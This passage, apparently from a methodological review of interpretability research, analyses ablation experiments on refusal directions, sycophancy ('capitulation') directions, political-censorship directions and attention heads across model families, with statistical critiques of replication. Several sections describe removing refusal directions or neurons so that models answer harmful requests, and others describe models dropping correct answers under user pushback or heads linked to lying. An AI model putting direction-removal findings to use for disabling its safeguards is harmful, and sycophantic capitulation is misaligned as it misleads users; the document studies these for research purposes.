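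With one model per family, the differences could reflect size or training recipe as easily as family, but they are still a good reason not to generalise from one family. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) found that copying middle-layer activations from an aligned Llama 3.2 model into its base version made aligned behaviour more common, and that a small subspace was enough for the full effect. It tested no other family, and Nakamura's results suggest that the subspace could be quite different in size in other families.

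### Five directions in Llama

Llama's refusal rate rose from 80% to 92% when Nakamura removed five directions instead of three. Nakamura also removed each of the five alone, which gives a rough test of whether their effects are additive.

| Direction removed | Refusal rate | Loss from 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| Second | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| Third | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Fourth | 0.94 | 0.03 |
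| Fifth | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Sum of the five losses | | 0.20 |
| All five together | 0.92 | 0.05 |

The joint loss is 0.15 smaller than the sum of the individual losses. Redundant parts would make it larger than the sum, so this gap counts against redundancy, which Nakamura suggests as one reading of Llama's results. The joint loss is even smaller than the loss from removing the first direction alone. If that difference is real, removing some directions partly undoes the damage from removing others, as happens when two parts cancel each other.

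It may not be real. Write $y_0$ for the intact model's refusal rate, $y_i$ for the rate without direction $i$, and $y_{\text{all}}$ for the rate without any of the five. The gap is

$$(y_0 - y_{\text{all}}) - \sum_{i=1}^{5}(y_0 - y_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} y_i - y_{\text{all}} - 4y_0.$$

Each rate has a variance of $y(1-y)/100$. If the seven measurements are independent, the variances add, with the baseline's multiplied by $4^2 = 16$:

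$$SE = \sqrt{0.00314 + 0.00074 + 16 \times 0.00029} \approx 0.09$$

The gap of −0.15 is about 1.6 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.03. An interaction is plausible but not established. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller if every condition used the same 100 prompts. More than half the variance comes from the baseline, so running the intact model on more prompts would be the most efficient way to reduce it.

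Redundancy is more plausible further down the list. Removing the first ten directions left Llama refusing 66% of the prompts, and removing ten more cut that to 10%. The second ten might have a large effect on their own, or they might matter only when the first ten are missing. Removing only the second ten would distinguish these possibilities, but Nakamura didn't test that condition. If the two effects are additive, the refusal rate there would be 41%. A higher rate would indicate redundancy, and a lower one would suggest that both groups are needed.

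### The same subspace with different factors

Filling in the missing cells would still leave the problem that nothing in the network requires researchers to use these particular directions. This problem doesn't arise with a safety gate, or even with an attention head. Ranking directions by size is a convention, and size is not a very good guide to importance. Llama's second direction had almost no effect on refusal, and in OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found the refusal direction among the 10% of dimensions with the least variation.

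Take two directions $r_1$ and $r_2$ of length one, at right angles, and rotate them by an angle $\theta$:

$$r_1' = \cos\theta\, r_1 + \sin\theta\, r_2, \qquad r_2' = -\sin\theta\, r_1 + \cos\theta\, r_2$$

Both pairs span the same plane, so removing both members of either pair has the same effect on the network, but the effect of removing only one member depends on which pair it comes from. Suppose that refusal depends only on the signal along $r_1$, which has strength 1, and that there is no signal along $r_2$. Removing $r_1$ then eliminates the signal, and removing $r_2$ does nothing. But removing $r_1'$ leaves a strength of $1 - \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta$ along $r_1$, and removing $r_2'$ leaves $\cos^2\theta$, so each leaves half the signal when $\theta$ is 45 degrees.

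Now suppose that the model refuses whenever the strength is above some threshold.

| Factors | Both present | One removed | Other removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ and $r_2$, either threshold | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Rotated by 45°, threshold 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | −100 points |
| Rotated by 45°, threshold 0.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | +100 points |

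A researcher who uses the original pair finds one necessary direction and one irrelevant one. If they use the rotated pair instead, the same network appears to have either two redundant directions or two that are both needed, depending on the threshold. The rotation changes both the main effects and the interactions, and only the cells with the whole plane present or removed stay the same. The results of a factorial ablation of directions therefore depend partly on which axes the researcher chose.

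This also makes concept cones harder to interpret. In the last row, removing either rotated direction stops refusal, although the model uses only one direction. A two-dimensional cone could therefore come from a single mechanism. This explanation is less convincing for larger cones, because if the signal is split evenly over five directions at right angles, removing one leaves 80% of it.

Wollschläger and colleagues offer a better reason for choosing particular directions. They found that two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because removing one in earlier layers changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. Ablating one factor can therefore partly change another, much like the design changes in Sengupta's study that altered two things at once. Wollschläger and colleagues call two directions representationally independent if removing either leaves the activations'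 cosine similarity with the other unchanged in every layer.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that approximately met this stricter standard, though each new one tended to have less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together made more harmful requests succeed, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the usual single direction. The researchers conclude that the directions act on distinct mechanisms. I find this more persuasive than the cones alone, because a model that used only one direction would be unlikely to give this result. But a success rate that rises with each removal is compatible with additive effects, redundancy or a mixture. The researchers also monitored the similarity only at the last token of the prompt.

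### A necessary part with another function

Even in a good set of factors, one shown to be necessary for refusal may have a different function. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a simulation of the MOS 6502, an early home computer chip that engineers understand completely. They treated three video games as the chip's behaviours, disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

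Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but it would be wrong to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that one game may happen to need and the others don't. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would generalise to other games.

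Gemma's leading direction may be like the transistor. Refusals stop without it, but it mostly reflects a change that alignment training made across all prompts. It would therefore be a mistake to call it the refusal direction just because refusal depends on it.

When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, refusals fell from 25% to zero on a set of test prompts, while a score for moral judgement changed by only 0.02. To find out what information refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of the activations between matched requests. Swapping a direction for perceived harm changed refusal. Adding broader moral content to the swap made little further difference to refusal, though it did affect the model's moral judgements. About three quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral content.

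That test covered one model and 42 pairs of requests. In a looser check on other families, Llama's refusals did draw on broad moral content, and the result for Qwen was unclear at that sample size. Directions with the same name, found by the same method, may therefore carry different information in different families.

### Losing the wording or the decision

An ablation can also change how a model refuses without changing whether it refuses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, studied ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. In each model, they identified 48 to 130 neurons that contribute to refusing harmful text. They searched three times, and before each new search they silenced the neurons already found, to expose any others that compensate for them.

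They then removed the neurons and measured refusals in two ways, by matching phrases such as "I can't" and by asking GPT-4o whether the model had actually declined. For four of the ten models and two sets of harmful prompts, the table gives the fall in refusals judged by GPT-4o divided by the fall in keyword refusals.

| Model | Fall by keywords, 200 prompts | Fall by judge, 200 prompts | Ratio, 200 prompts | Ratio, 472 other prompts |
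|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.5 points | 2.0 points | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.5 points | 7.5 points | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22.5 points | 21.0 points | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 17.0 points | 8.0 points | 0.47 | 1.88 |

A ratio near zero means the model mostly dropped its stock phrases and kept refusing in other words. A ratio above one means judged refusals fell more than keyword-matched refusals, presumably because some answers kept a phrase like "I'm sorry" while supplying the harmful content. Keyword matching can therefore overstate or understate the drop in refusals.

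Gemma is the hardest case to interpret. Removing its neurons changed almost only the wording on one set of prompts, but on the other it changed the decision about as much as the wording. Any description of what those neurons control therefore has to specify the prompts.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing a late-layer refusal direction from Gemma-2-9B, one of the models Nakamura tested, turned answers beginning "I cannot provide instructions" into warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". A list of first-person phrases would miss those warnings. Nakamura removed different directions, so this result doesn't establish that missed warnings caused Gemma's fall to zero. A judge's labels for Nakamura's Gemma answers would settle the question.

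The choice of measure also affects how many directions a behaviour seems to need. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five directions from one layer lowered keyword refusals of harmful text by 5 points, and removing 100 lowered them by 7. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that text safety is concentrated in about five directions. However, removing the 105 neurons they identified in the same model cut judged refusals of direct harmful requests from 85% to 13%. The tests used different prompts and measures, but the small drop and the plateau after it could equally mean that the directions missed most of the mechanism. The evidence for concentration is stronger in GLM-4.1V, where removing five directions lowered keyword refusals by 48 points.

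### Refusals for different reasons

Models also decline requests because they lack the knowledge or ability to fulfil them. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each of eleven categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests for things the model can't do. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts by similar amounts, but the style of refusal depended on the direction.

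Removing a direction showed more separation between types of refusal. Without the direction for safety refusals, the model almost stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused about 30% to 50% of incomplete or unsupported requests. The size of the effect on those requests is unclear, because Joad and colleagues built their main test set so that the intact model declined exactly half the prompts it should decline. If the same was true of these categories, a rate of 50% would mean no change. Removing a direction averaged over all eleven categories suppressed refusals much more widely, so here too the result depends on how the researcher defines the factor.

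Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared two reasons for refusing with much closer controls. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same form. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unknowable, another asks for something sensitive, and each of these has a nearly identical partner that the model should answer. They calculated each direction as the average difference between the refused prompts and their partners.

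In six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the knowledge and safety directions had cosine similarities between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Classifiers that Son and colleagues trained to recognise safety refusals from the activations were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. The knowledge prompts may contain an easy extra cue, such as an invented name, that doesn't help with the safety prompts.

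Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing through a shared mechanism and later specifies the reason. To separate the two stages, they split each of the two refusal directions into a shared part, which is their midpoint, and a remainder specific to the type of refusal. The remainders separated sharply in the final layers. Some of this separation is guaranteed, because two directions of equal length always have equal and opposite remainders around their midpoint, but the pattern persisted when they took the remainder from earlier layers.

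Adding the directions generally increased refusals, and adding the remainders changed the reasons that models gave. Son and colleagues also removed the attention heads that contributed most to the knowledge remainder. This shrank that signal in the activations, but they did not measure the effect on refusals. Their evidence that both kinds of refusal share a mechanism therefore comes only from similarity and from the addition experiments.

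No full factorial ablation of the internal components of refusal seems to have been published. Nakamura's tests of Llama's five leading directions cover eight of the 32 combinations. Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the neurons for harmful text and those for harmful images separately but never together. Their factorial test set varies the images and questions rather than the components.

Son and colleagues' prompts would suit a small factorial experiment. The two remainders lie on a single line, so there are only two factors, the shared direction and that line. Testing all four kinds of prompt with neither, either or both factors removed would take 16 cells and about 3,400 answers, with no retraining. If Son and colleagues are right, removing the shared direction should stop both kinds of refusal, while removing the line should leave the refusal rate unchanged but make the model's stated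 reasons less distinct. A keyword count couldn't detect the change in reasons, so the experiment would need to score the decision and the stated reason separately.

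## Sycophancy in eight models and what a replication has to show

Nakamura tested only one model per family, which left the effects of family and size mixed together. Testing several sizes within each family helps to separate them. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) did this for sycophancy, a chat model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. They studied a form they call capitulation, in which a model gives a correct answer but drops it when the user objects.

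The researchers tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion. They published their hypotheses, pass marks and order of work before collecting any data.

### Pushback on a correct answer

The experiment uses 568 trivia questions. The model answers a question, the user objects, and the model answers again. The main results count only questions that the model answered correctly the first time.

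The four kinds of pushback are simple doubt ("Are you certain about that?"), an appeal to expert authority, an expression of distress, and a claim that other people disagree. Each kind has five wordings, and a fixed rule assigns one to each combination of question and kind, so all eight models receive the same objections.

Another language model grades the second answer. A flip means the tested model commits to a wrong answer, a hold means it keeps the right one, and an abandonment means it withdraws its answer without giving another.

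The five wordings corrected a mistake in the researchers' previous paper, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), which used only one sentence for each kind of pushback. In that paper, Llama-1B flipped on 32 questions only under emotional pushback and on 8 only under simple doubt, an odds ratio of 4.0. With five wordings and more questions, the counts were 30 and 35. The original effect was statistically significant, but it seems to have depended on the particular sentences.

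### A direction that passes at 7 billion parameters

To find a capitulation direction, Aamir and Bin Adil recorded each model's activations just before its second answer. For every question with both a flip and a hold, they subtracted the average activation before a hold from the average before a flip, then averaged these differences over questions.

As a validation gate, they required each direction to separate flips from holds with an AUC of at least 0.70 on questions left out of its calculation, and to beat a threshold based on shuffled labels. Testing on left-out questions matters a great deal with so few examples. In a pilot for the earlier study, a direction scored 0.81 on the questions used to calculate it and 0.53, close to chance, on others.

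The next table gives the results and an odds ratio comparing emotional pushback with simple doubt. A ratio below 1 means that simple doubt caused more flips.

| Model | Flip rate | Odds ratio, emotional to simple | AUC | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 17.9% | 1.00 | 0.678 | Fail |
| Qwen-1.5B | 31.0% | 0.41 | 0.632 | Fail |
| Qwen-3B | 23.7% | 0.80 | 0.617 | Fail |
| Qwen-7B | 18.3% | 0.31 | 0.778 | Pass |
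| Qwen-14B | 15.1% | 0.30 | 0.720 | Pass |
| Llama-1B | 34.6% | 0.86 | 0.569 | Fail |
| Llama-3B | 44.2% | 1.76 | 0.655 | Fail |
| Llama-8B | 31.9% | 2.37 | 0.710 | Pass |

Only the models with at least 7 billion parameters passed. Llama-8B passed so narrowly that it might have failed on another sample of questions. Aamir and Bin Adil give no confidence intervals for the AUCs. Qwen-0.5B had only 17 questions with both outcomes, so its failure is weak evidence.

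As a positive control, they used the same method to find a direction separating prompts with pushback from prompts without it. The AUC was 1.000 in all eight models, so a software fault is unlikely to explain the failures. But this test is easy because the two sets of prompts differ in length and wording, so it doesn't show that the method would find a much fainter signal of capitulation.

The capitulation direction may also partly measure which kind of pushback the model received. Each question appears once with each kind, so a flip and a hold on the same question always come from different kinds of pushback. In Qwen-7B, simple doubt would be overrepresented among the flips and emotional pushback among the holds. Shuffling the labels also breaks the link between the labels and the kind of pushback, so a direction that only detected the kind of pushback could still exceed the shuffled threshold.

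The published figures fit this concern. When Qwen-0.5B is excluded, models whose odds ratios are further from 1 (on a log scale) tend to have higher AUCs, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Model size could also contribute to this pattern. Aamir and Bin Adil checked for the problem by calculating a separate direction within each kind of pushback, and all the directions had positive cosine similarities with one another. Capitulation therefore probably accounts for some of the signal, though the lowest similarity in Qwen-7B was only 0.10. Giving each question several wordings of the same kind of pushback would allow a cleaner comparison.

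### Removing the direction

Aamir and Bin Adil projected the direction out of every layer in three models and measured flips on questions they hadn't used to find it.

| Model | Gate | Flip rate before | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Fail, 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen-7B | Pass, 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-8B | Pass, 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

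The researchers did not ablate Qwen-14B, although their plan required an ablation for any model that passed the gate. They deferred it under a spending limit set in advance, and they predict that the ablation would have no effect.

In Qwen-7B, the ablation removed about a quarter of the flips. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) similarly reports that a sycophancy direction can control a model's behaviour but captures only part of what produces sycophancy naturally.

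Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's margin over the 0.70 pass mark predicts whether removing it changes behaviour. Three models are very few for such a claim, and the estimates don't follow the order of the margins. Removing the direction that missed the pass mark reduced flips by 2.1 points, while removing the one that barely passed increased them by 1.4.

The contrast between the two Qwen models is also weaker than it looks. The interval for Qwen-7B excludes zero and the one for Qwen-1.5B doesn't, but each interval tests one model against zero. Comparing the models requires a test of the difference between their effects, $d_1$ and $d_2$:

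$$z = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}}$$

A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard errors are 1.8 points for Qwen-7B, 2.0 for Qwen-1.5B and 1.7 for Llama-8B. If the estimates are independent, the comparisons are:

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B | 2.7 points | 2.7 | −2.7 to 8.1 |
| Qwen-7B and Llama-8B | 6.2 points | 2.5 | 1.3 to 11.1 |

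The data provide no good evidence that the ablation worked better in the larger Qwen. A mixed result can easily arise even when the effects are identical. Suppose an ablation truly lowers flips by 4 points in each of two models, and each estimate has a standard error of 2. Each estimate then has about a 52% chance of being significant, so there is about a 50% chance that exactly one will be.

The data also don't show that the two Qwen effects are equal, because the interval for their difference includes 8 points. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a replication study of how models plan rhymes, warns against treating overlapping intervals as evidence of equivalence and recommends reporting the smallest effect that a design can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.7 points between the Qwens, a study would need about eight times as many questions.

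The difference between Qwen-7B and Llama-8B is better supported, but it depends on how the researchers count abandonments. Excluding them changes Llama-8B's estimate to +0.4, with an interval from −3.8 to +4.7. If Qwen-7B's estimate stays about the same, which is likely because that model rarely abandoned an answer, the difference shrinks to 5.2 points with a standard error of about 2.8 and is no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

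Qwen-1.5B also served as the negative control, because removing a direction that failed the gate was expected to do nothing. Its interval includes a reduction of 5.9 points, so this control can't rule out an effect as large as Qwen-7B's. Ablating an irrelevant direction in Qwen-7B, matched for the size of the change, would have been a much more informative control.

### Five measurement hazards

Aamir and Bin Adil describe five technical choices that could have changed their conclusions. Each could also make an ablation appear to work in one model and fail in another.

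They found that a model's grades at 32-bit precision matched its grades in two 16-bit formats in only 88.4% and 89.6% of cases. Many of these differences may cancel out when grades are averaged, and using the same precision before and after an ablation removes much of the problem. But a researcher who runs small models in 32 bits and large ones in 16 to save memory will confound model size with precision.

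In Qwen-1.5B, simple doubt caused more flips than emotional pushback, with an odds ratio of 0.41. When Aamir and Bin Adil counted abandonments along with flips, the direction reversed, with a ratio of 1.47, but that result was not significant. The grading method also matters. In their earlier study, searching for the correct answer's text underestimated the flip rate by 18 points in one model and 24 in the other, because a reply such as "it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains "Mars".

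Some of the new wordings did not explicitly ask the model to reconsider. When a user said that friends disagreed, a model might reply that it had no friends, and the grader could count this as abandoning the answer. The grader recorded abandonment 0.9% of the time with the original wordings and 25% to 30% of the time with three of the four new ones. A second round of grading found that 50% to 99% of apparent abandonments, depending on the model, were replies of this type.

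Changing activations during a run required a different program from the one used for ordinary testing. With that program, Llama-8B got stuck repeating itself in 13% of cases, compared with under 1% normally. This happened equally often with and without the ablation, so it doesn't bias the estimate in an obvious way. But Llama-8B was behaving abnormally during the test, which weakens the comparison with Qwen-7B.

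The researchers also searched for capitulation signals in individual attention heads, of which Qwen-7B has 784. They initially set each head's threshold at two standard deviations above its average score with shuffled labels, but some heads' shuffled scores varied so much that this threshold was almost impossible to reach. Qwen-7B's best head scored 0.840, which was below its own threshold of 0.924 but above 0.821, a threshold that already accounted for searching all the heads. Comparing the best real score with the best score from each shuffle works better because it doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution.

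The grader agreed with a human on 81% of 200 answers, but all of those answers came from Qwen-1.5B and Llama-1B. Its accuracy on answers from the larger models, whose results support the main claims, is unknown.

### Political refusal in four models

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) studied how models from Chinese and American developers refuse or evade questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors. Frank calculated a direction for political sensitivity and removed it from four models. Three of them, GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, then gave mostly or partly accurate answers. Qwen3-8B instead made up facts, for example replacing the Tiananmen Square massacre with Pearl Harbor. Frank concludes that Qwen's direction was entangled with factual knowledge, so removing it also removed what the model knew about the events.

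Qwen's wrong answers are strong evidence that a fall in refusals isn't enough to establish a component's role. Qwen stopped refusing, but it also lost almost all of its accurate answers. Of 96 responses, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 19% were incoherent and only 1% were accurate.

Entanglement is a reasonable explanation, but some of the false answers could come from pushing the activations far outside their normal range. An ordinary ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction by subtracting it once. In Qwen, Frank subtracted between 2 and 20 times that part. Subtracting it twice reverses the signal, and subtracting it eight times makes the reversed signal seven times as strong as the original.

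Frank also applied a safety-refusal direction to Qwen, which produced no wrong events and only 6% wrong dates. This makes general damage a less likely explanation. However, the model still refused or evaded in 58% of those responses, so it had fewer chances to state a false fact.

A floor effect limits the evidence from the other three models. Of the 48 test prompts, GLM originally refused five, Phi three and DeepSeek two, so eliminating refusals changed very few answers. Of 32 answers pooled across models, 15 were accurate before the ablation and 17 afterwards. One control ablation in Phi raised its refusals from three to seven, a bigger change than eliminating all three would have been.

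A researcher therefore has to check that the behaviour is common enough in every model before comparing ablations. For instance, only two of the 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned became misaligned with both seeds. A low refusal rate may also mean that a model expresses the behaviour in another way. Qwen3-8B refused 25% of Chinese-language political prompts. Two newer Qwen3.5 models refused none, but answered with the strongest government-approved framing on the grader's scale. A researcher who counted only refusals would find no behaviour to remove from the newer models.

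Small sets of prompts can make models look different when they aren't. In Frank's initial test with eight prompts, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 appeared to censor Chinese political questions 88 percentage points more often than matched Western ones. With 32 prompts, the gap was 9 points. The gap for Baidu's ERNIE went from −50 points to +74.

### The same heads under different prompts

An attention-head intervention can also fail in the model where researchers discovered it. Dotsinski and colleagues retested one such intervention in GPT-2 small using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can continue with the fact, "Apple", or copy "Google" from the prompt.

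The intervention, though called an ablation, multiplies two heads' attention to the false word by five. These heads suppress copying, so strengthening them makes the factual answer more likely. One of them, L10.h7, also counteracts the primary heads on the name-completion task. In GPT-2 small, the intervention raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues chose heads by the same method and tried both switching off a head that promoted copying and strengthening two that opposed it. The share of factual answers rose only from 15% to 22%.

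The behaviour may depend on more heads in Llama, as the researchers suggest, or their method may have selected the wrong ones. The method reads predictions directly from a network's intermediate layers, which can be unreliable in larger models. An ablation result can therefore fail to replicate because the researchers did not find the matching component.

The original result also depended partly on the subjects of the prompts. More than half the original dataset was about cars or computers, where the product name often contains the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". After the intervention, factual answers outnumbered copied ones in only three subject areas. A replication in another model that reused these prompts could therefore succeed without showing that the heads have the same role elsewhere.

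Dotsinski and colleagues also replaced "Redefine" with other words and concluded that the intervention's effectiveness depends largely on which word is used, but that conclusion depends on the scale.

| Model and first word | Factual before | Factual after | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% | 28.9 | 23 |
| GPT-2 small, "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.2% | 41.2 | 16 |
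| GPT-2 small, "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% | 43.9 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "Redefine" | 15% | 22% | 7 | 1.6 |

Of the three first words shown for GPT-2 small, "Review" had the smallest gain in percentage points but the largest gain in odds. The effect is weaker in Llama on either scale, so the evidence for a difference between models is more robust than the evidence for a difference between first words. A replication should choose its scale in advance and report the rates before and after, so that readers can check the result on the other scale.

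### Matching components across models

A researcher can't replicate a result about head 7 in layer 10 by removing head 7 in layer 10 of another model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's position within a layer is arbitrary, even in two models with the same architecture and training data. He proposes comparing components by their function, as a minimum requirement, and also by their position, their connections, their location in weight space, and when they appear during training.

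Trott tested two of these comparisons on heads that attend to the preceding token, using nine random seeds for each of four Pythia models. The heads appeared after about the same amount of training in every run, but often in different layers, so a rule that matches heads by layer would miss many of them.

Attention patterns provide another way to match heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained small models with different seeds and ran all the copies on the same prompts. For each head, they searched the same layer of another copy for the head with the most similar attention pattern, using

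$$s(i) = \max_j \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\big(A_i(p),\, B_j(p)\big).$$

$A_i(p)$ is the attention pattern of head $i$ on prompt $p$ in one copy, $B_j(p)$ is the pattern of head $j$ in the other, and $P$ is the set of prompts. In one eight-layer design, average similarity fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in a middle layer. Residual-stream activations were more consistent across copies than individual heads were.

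However, two heads with similar attention patterns can have different effects on the output. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) selected groups of heads by attention pattern in three models and removed each group. The table gives the change in accuracy on the name-completion task, in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
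| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Attend to the repeated, wrong name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Under the same selection rule, the heads with the greatest causal importance were in a different group each time. Removing heads that attend to the right name even improved Pythia's accuracy. A researcher who compared only attention patterns would count these heads as a match, but their role did not replicate.

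Xu also removed ten random sets of heads from the same layers for each comparison. This control changed the interpretation of results on another task, in which models continue a sequence such as the days of the week. Removing the selected heads from OLMo lowered accuracy by 81 points, but removing random sets lowered it by 58 on average. Most of the apparent effect was therefore general damage to early layers, which a replication without this control could have mistaken for a shared mechanism.

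Selecting heads by their effect avoids the problem with attention patterns but can become circular. If a researcher removes each head in a new model in turn, picks the ones that change refusal most and reports that removing them changes refusal, some success is guaranteed. The researcher has to fix the selection rule in advance and use different prompts to select the heads and to test them. The rule should also specify what counts as finding no match.

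Directions need matching too. Frank transferred Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4-9B, and refusals barely changed, going from five out of 48 to four. The two models' political directions had a cosine similarity of 0.004. But separately trained models have different coordinate systems, so even directions with the same function could have a similarity near zero. The failed transfer shows that the coordinates don't match, but not that the directions differ in function. Researchers can instead recalculate the direction in each model with the same prompts and procedure, or learn a translation between the models' activations from unrelated text.

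Even recalculated directions depend on the prompts. In an early layer of GLM, the similarity between political and safety directions was 0.93 with one set of political prompts and 0.16 with another. Using different prompts for different models could create a false difference between the models.

### Counting independent models

Aamir and Bin Adil's eight models provide fewer than eight independent tests because some of them are related. Meta made Llama-1B and Llama-3B by removing parts of Llama-8B and then training what remained to imitate larger Llama models, so a feature common to all three may have a single origin. The Qwen models were pretrained separately, but they come from one developer and probably share much of their data and training recipe.

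The formula for effective sample size gives a rough estimate of the loss. If models in the same family had a correlation of 0.5 and each family contributed four models, eight models would provide about as much information as 3.2 independent ones. As with Ludvig's replications, running more trials on each model wouldn't increase that number.

For a claim about new model families, variation between families sets a limit on the precision. Suppose that a study tests $M$ models from each of $F$ families. The variance of the average ablation effect is

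$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_F^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_E^2}{FM},$$

where $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance between families, $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models in a family, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the measurement error for one model. Adding siblings reduces only the second term. With two families, a 95% interval based on the family averages has to extend 12.7 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 2.6 for six families. Two families can reveal a striking difference or a promising similarity, but they can't support much of a generalisation.

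Models from different developers can also be related, because they share training data or because one was trained on another's answers. DeepSeek-R1-7B, one of the four models in Frank's study, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, so its result is not fully independent of Qwen's.

Xu's three models differ in architecture or training data, but each comes from a single training run. Bali and colleagues found that heads vary between seeds, so part of the difference between Xu's models could be due to chance. Testing several seeds of each design would show whether models differ more between designs than between seeds of the same design.

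### Behaviour, role and interaction

Researchers can replicate a behaviour, a component's role in it, or an interaction between components. One equation separates these claims. For model $m$, let $p$ be the probability of the behaviour, and let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when components A and B are removed and 0 when they are present:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \mu_m + \beta_m a + \gamma_m b + \delta_m ab$$

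Here $\mu_m$ is the log-odds of the behaviour in the intact model, $\beta_m$ is the effect of removing A while B is present, $\gamma_m$ is the effect of removing B while A is present, and $\delta_m$ is the interaction. The subscript $m$ allows these quantities to vary between models. A model-by-ablation term tests whether $\beta_m$ does vary, and the same test applies to $\gamma_m$ and $\delta_m$. Researchers who prefer percentage points can use the same terms without the logit.

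Capitulation replicated across all eight of Aamir and Bin Adil's models, with flip rates from 15% to 44%, but its pattern was less consistent. Simple doubt caused more flips than emotional pushback in Qwen-7B, and fewer in Llama-8B. Aamir and Bin Adil predicted that pushback would always turn correct answers wrong at a higher rate than it corrected wrong ones. This held in the small models, where the ratio of the two rates was 5.0 in Qwen-0.5B, but the ratio fell to 1.0 in Llama-8B and 0.7 in Qwen-14B.

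Models can share a behaviour without the same component causing it in each. The effect of removing the capitulation direction in Qwen-7B did not replicate in Llama-8B. Necessity and sufficiency may also replicate independently of each other. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports intervention results showing that heads linked to both sycophancy and lying were sufficient in models from 2 to 70 billion parameters. Mean ablation showed that the heads were necessary in Mistral-7B but not at 70 billion parameters. The paper attributes this to greater redundancy in larger models, which is plausible, but confirming it would require removing the original heads together with the components suspected of substituting for them.

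Two models might both depend on components A and B but differ in how the components interact. One might work with either component alone, while the other needs both. A replication therefore needs all four cells of the factorial design in every model. Gong and colleagues' test of backup heads in eight models lacked one of these cells.

Drake and Eberstadt came closer with their insecure-code experiment, where the interaction between bad answers and fine-tuning method had the same sign with and without instruction training. But both versions of the model shared pretrained weights, so the experiment tested whether the pattern survived instruction training. Repeating it on another model family would be a more independent test.

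Interactions also need far more data to compare than single effects do. With $n$ independent prompts in each cell and rates near $p$, the difference between two models' interactions, measured as a proportion, has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{8p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a rate of 50%, 100 prompts per cell give a 95% interval of about 28 percentage points either side of the interaction estimate. Narrowing it to 10 points either side takes about 770 prompts in each of the eight cells. Small studies are therefore likely to produce many interactions that are significant in one model but not in another, even when both models have the same underlying pattern.
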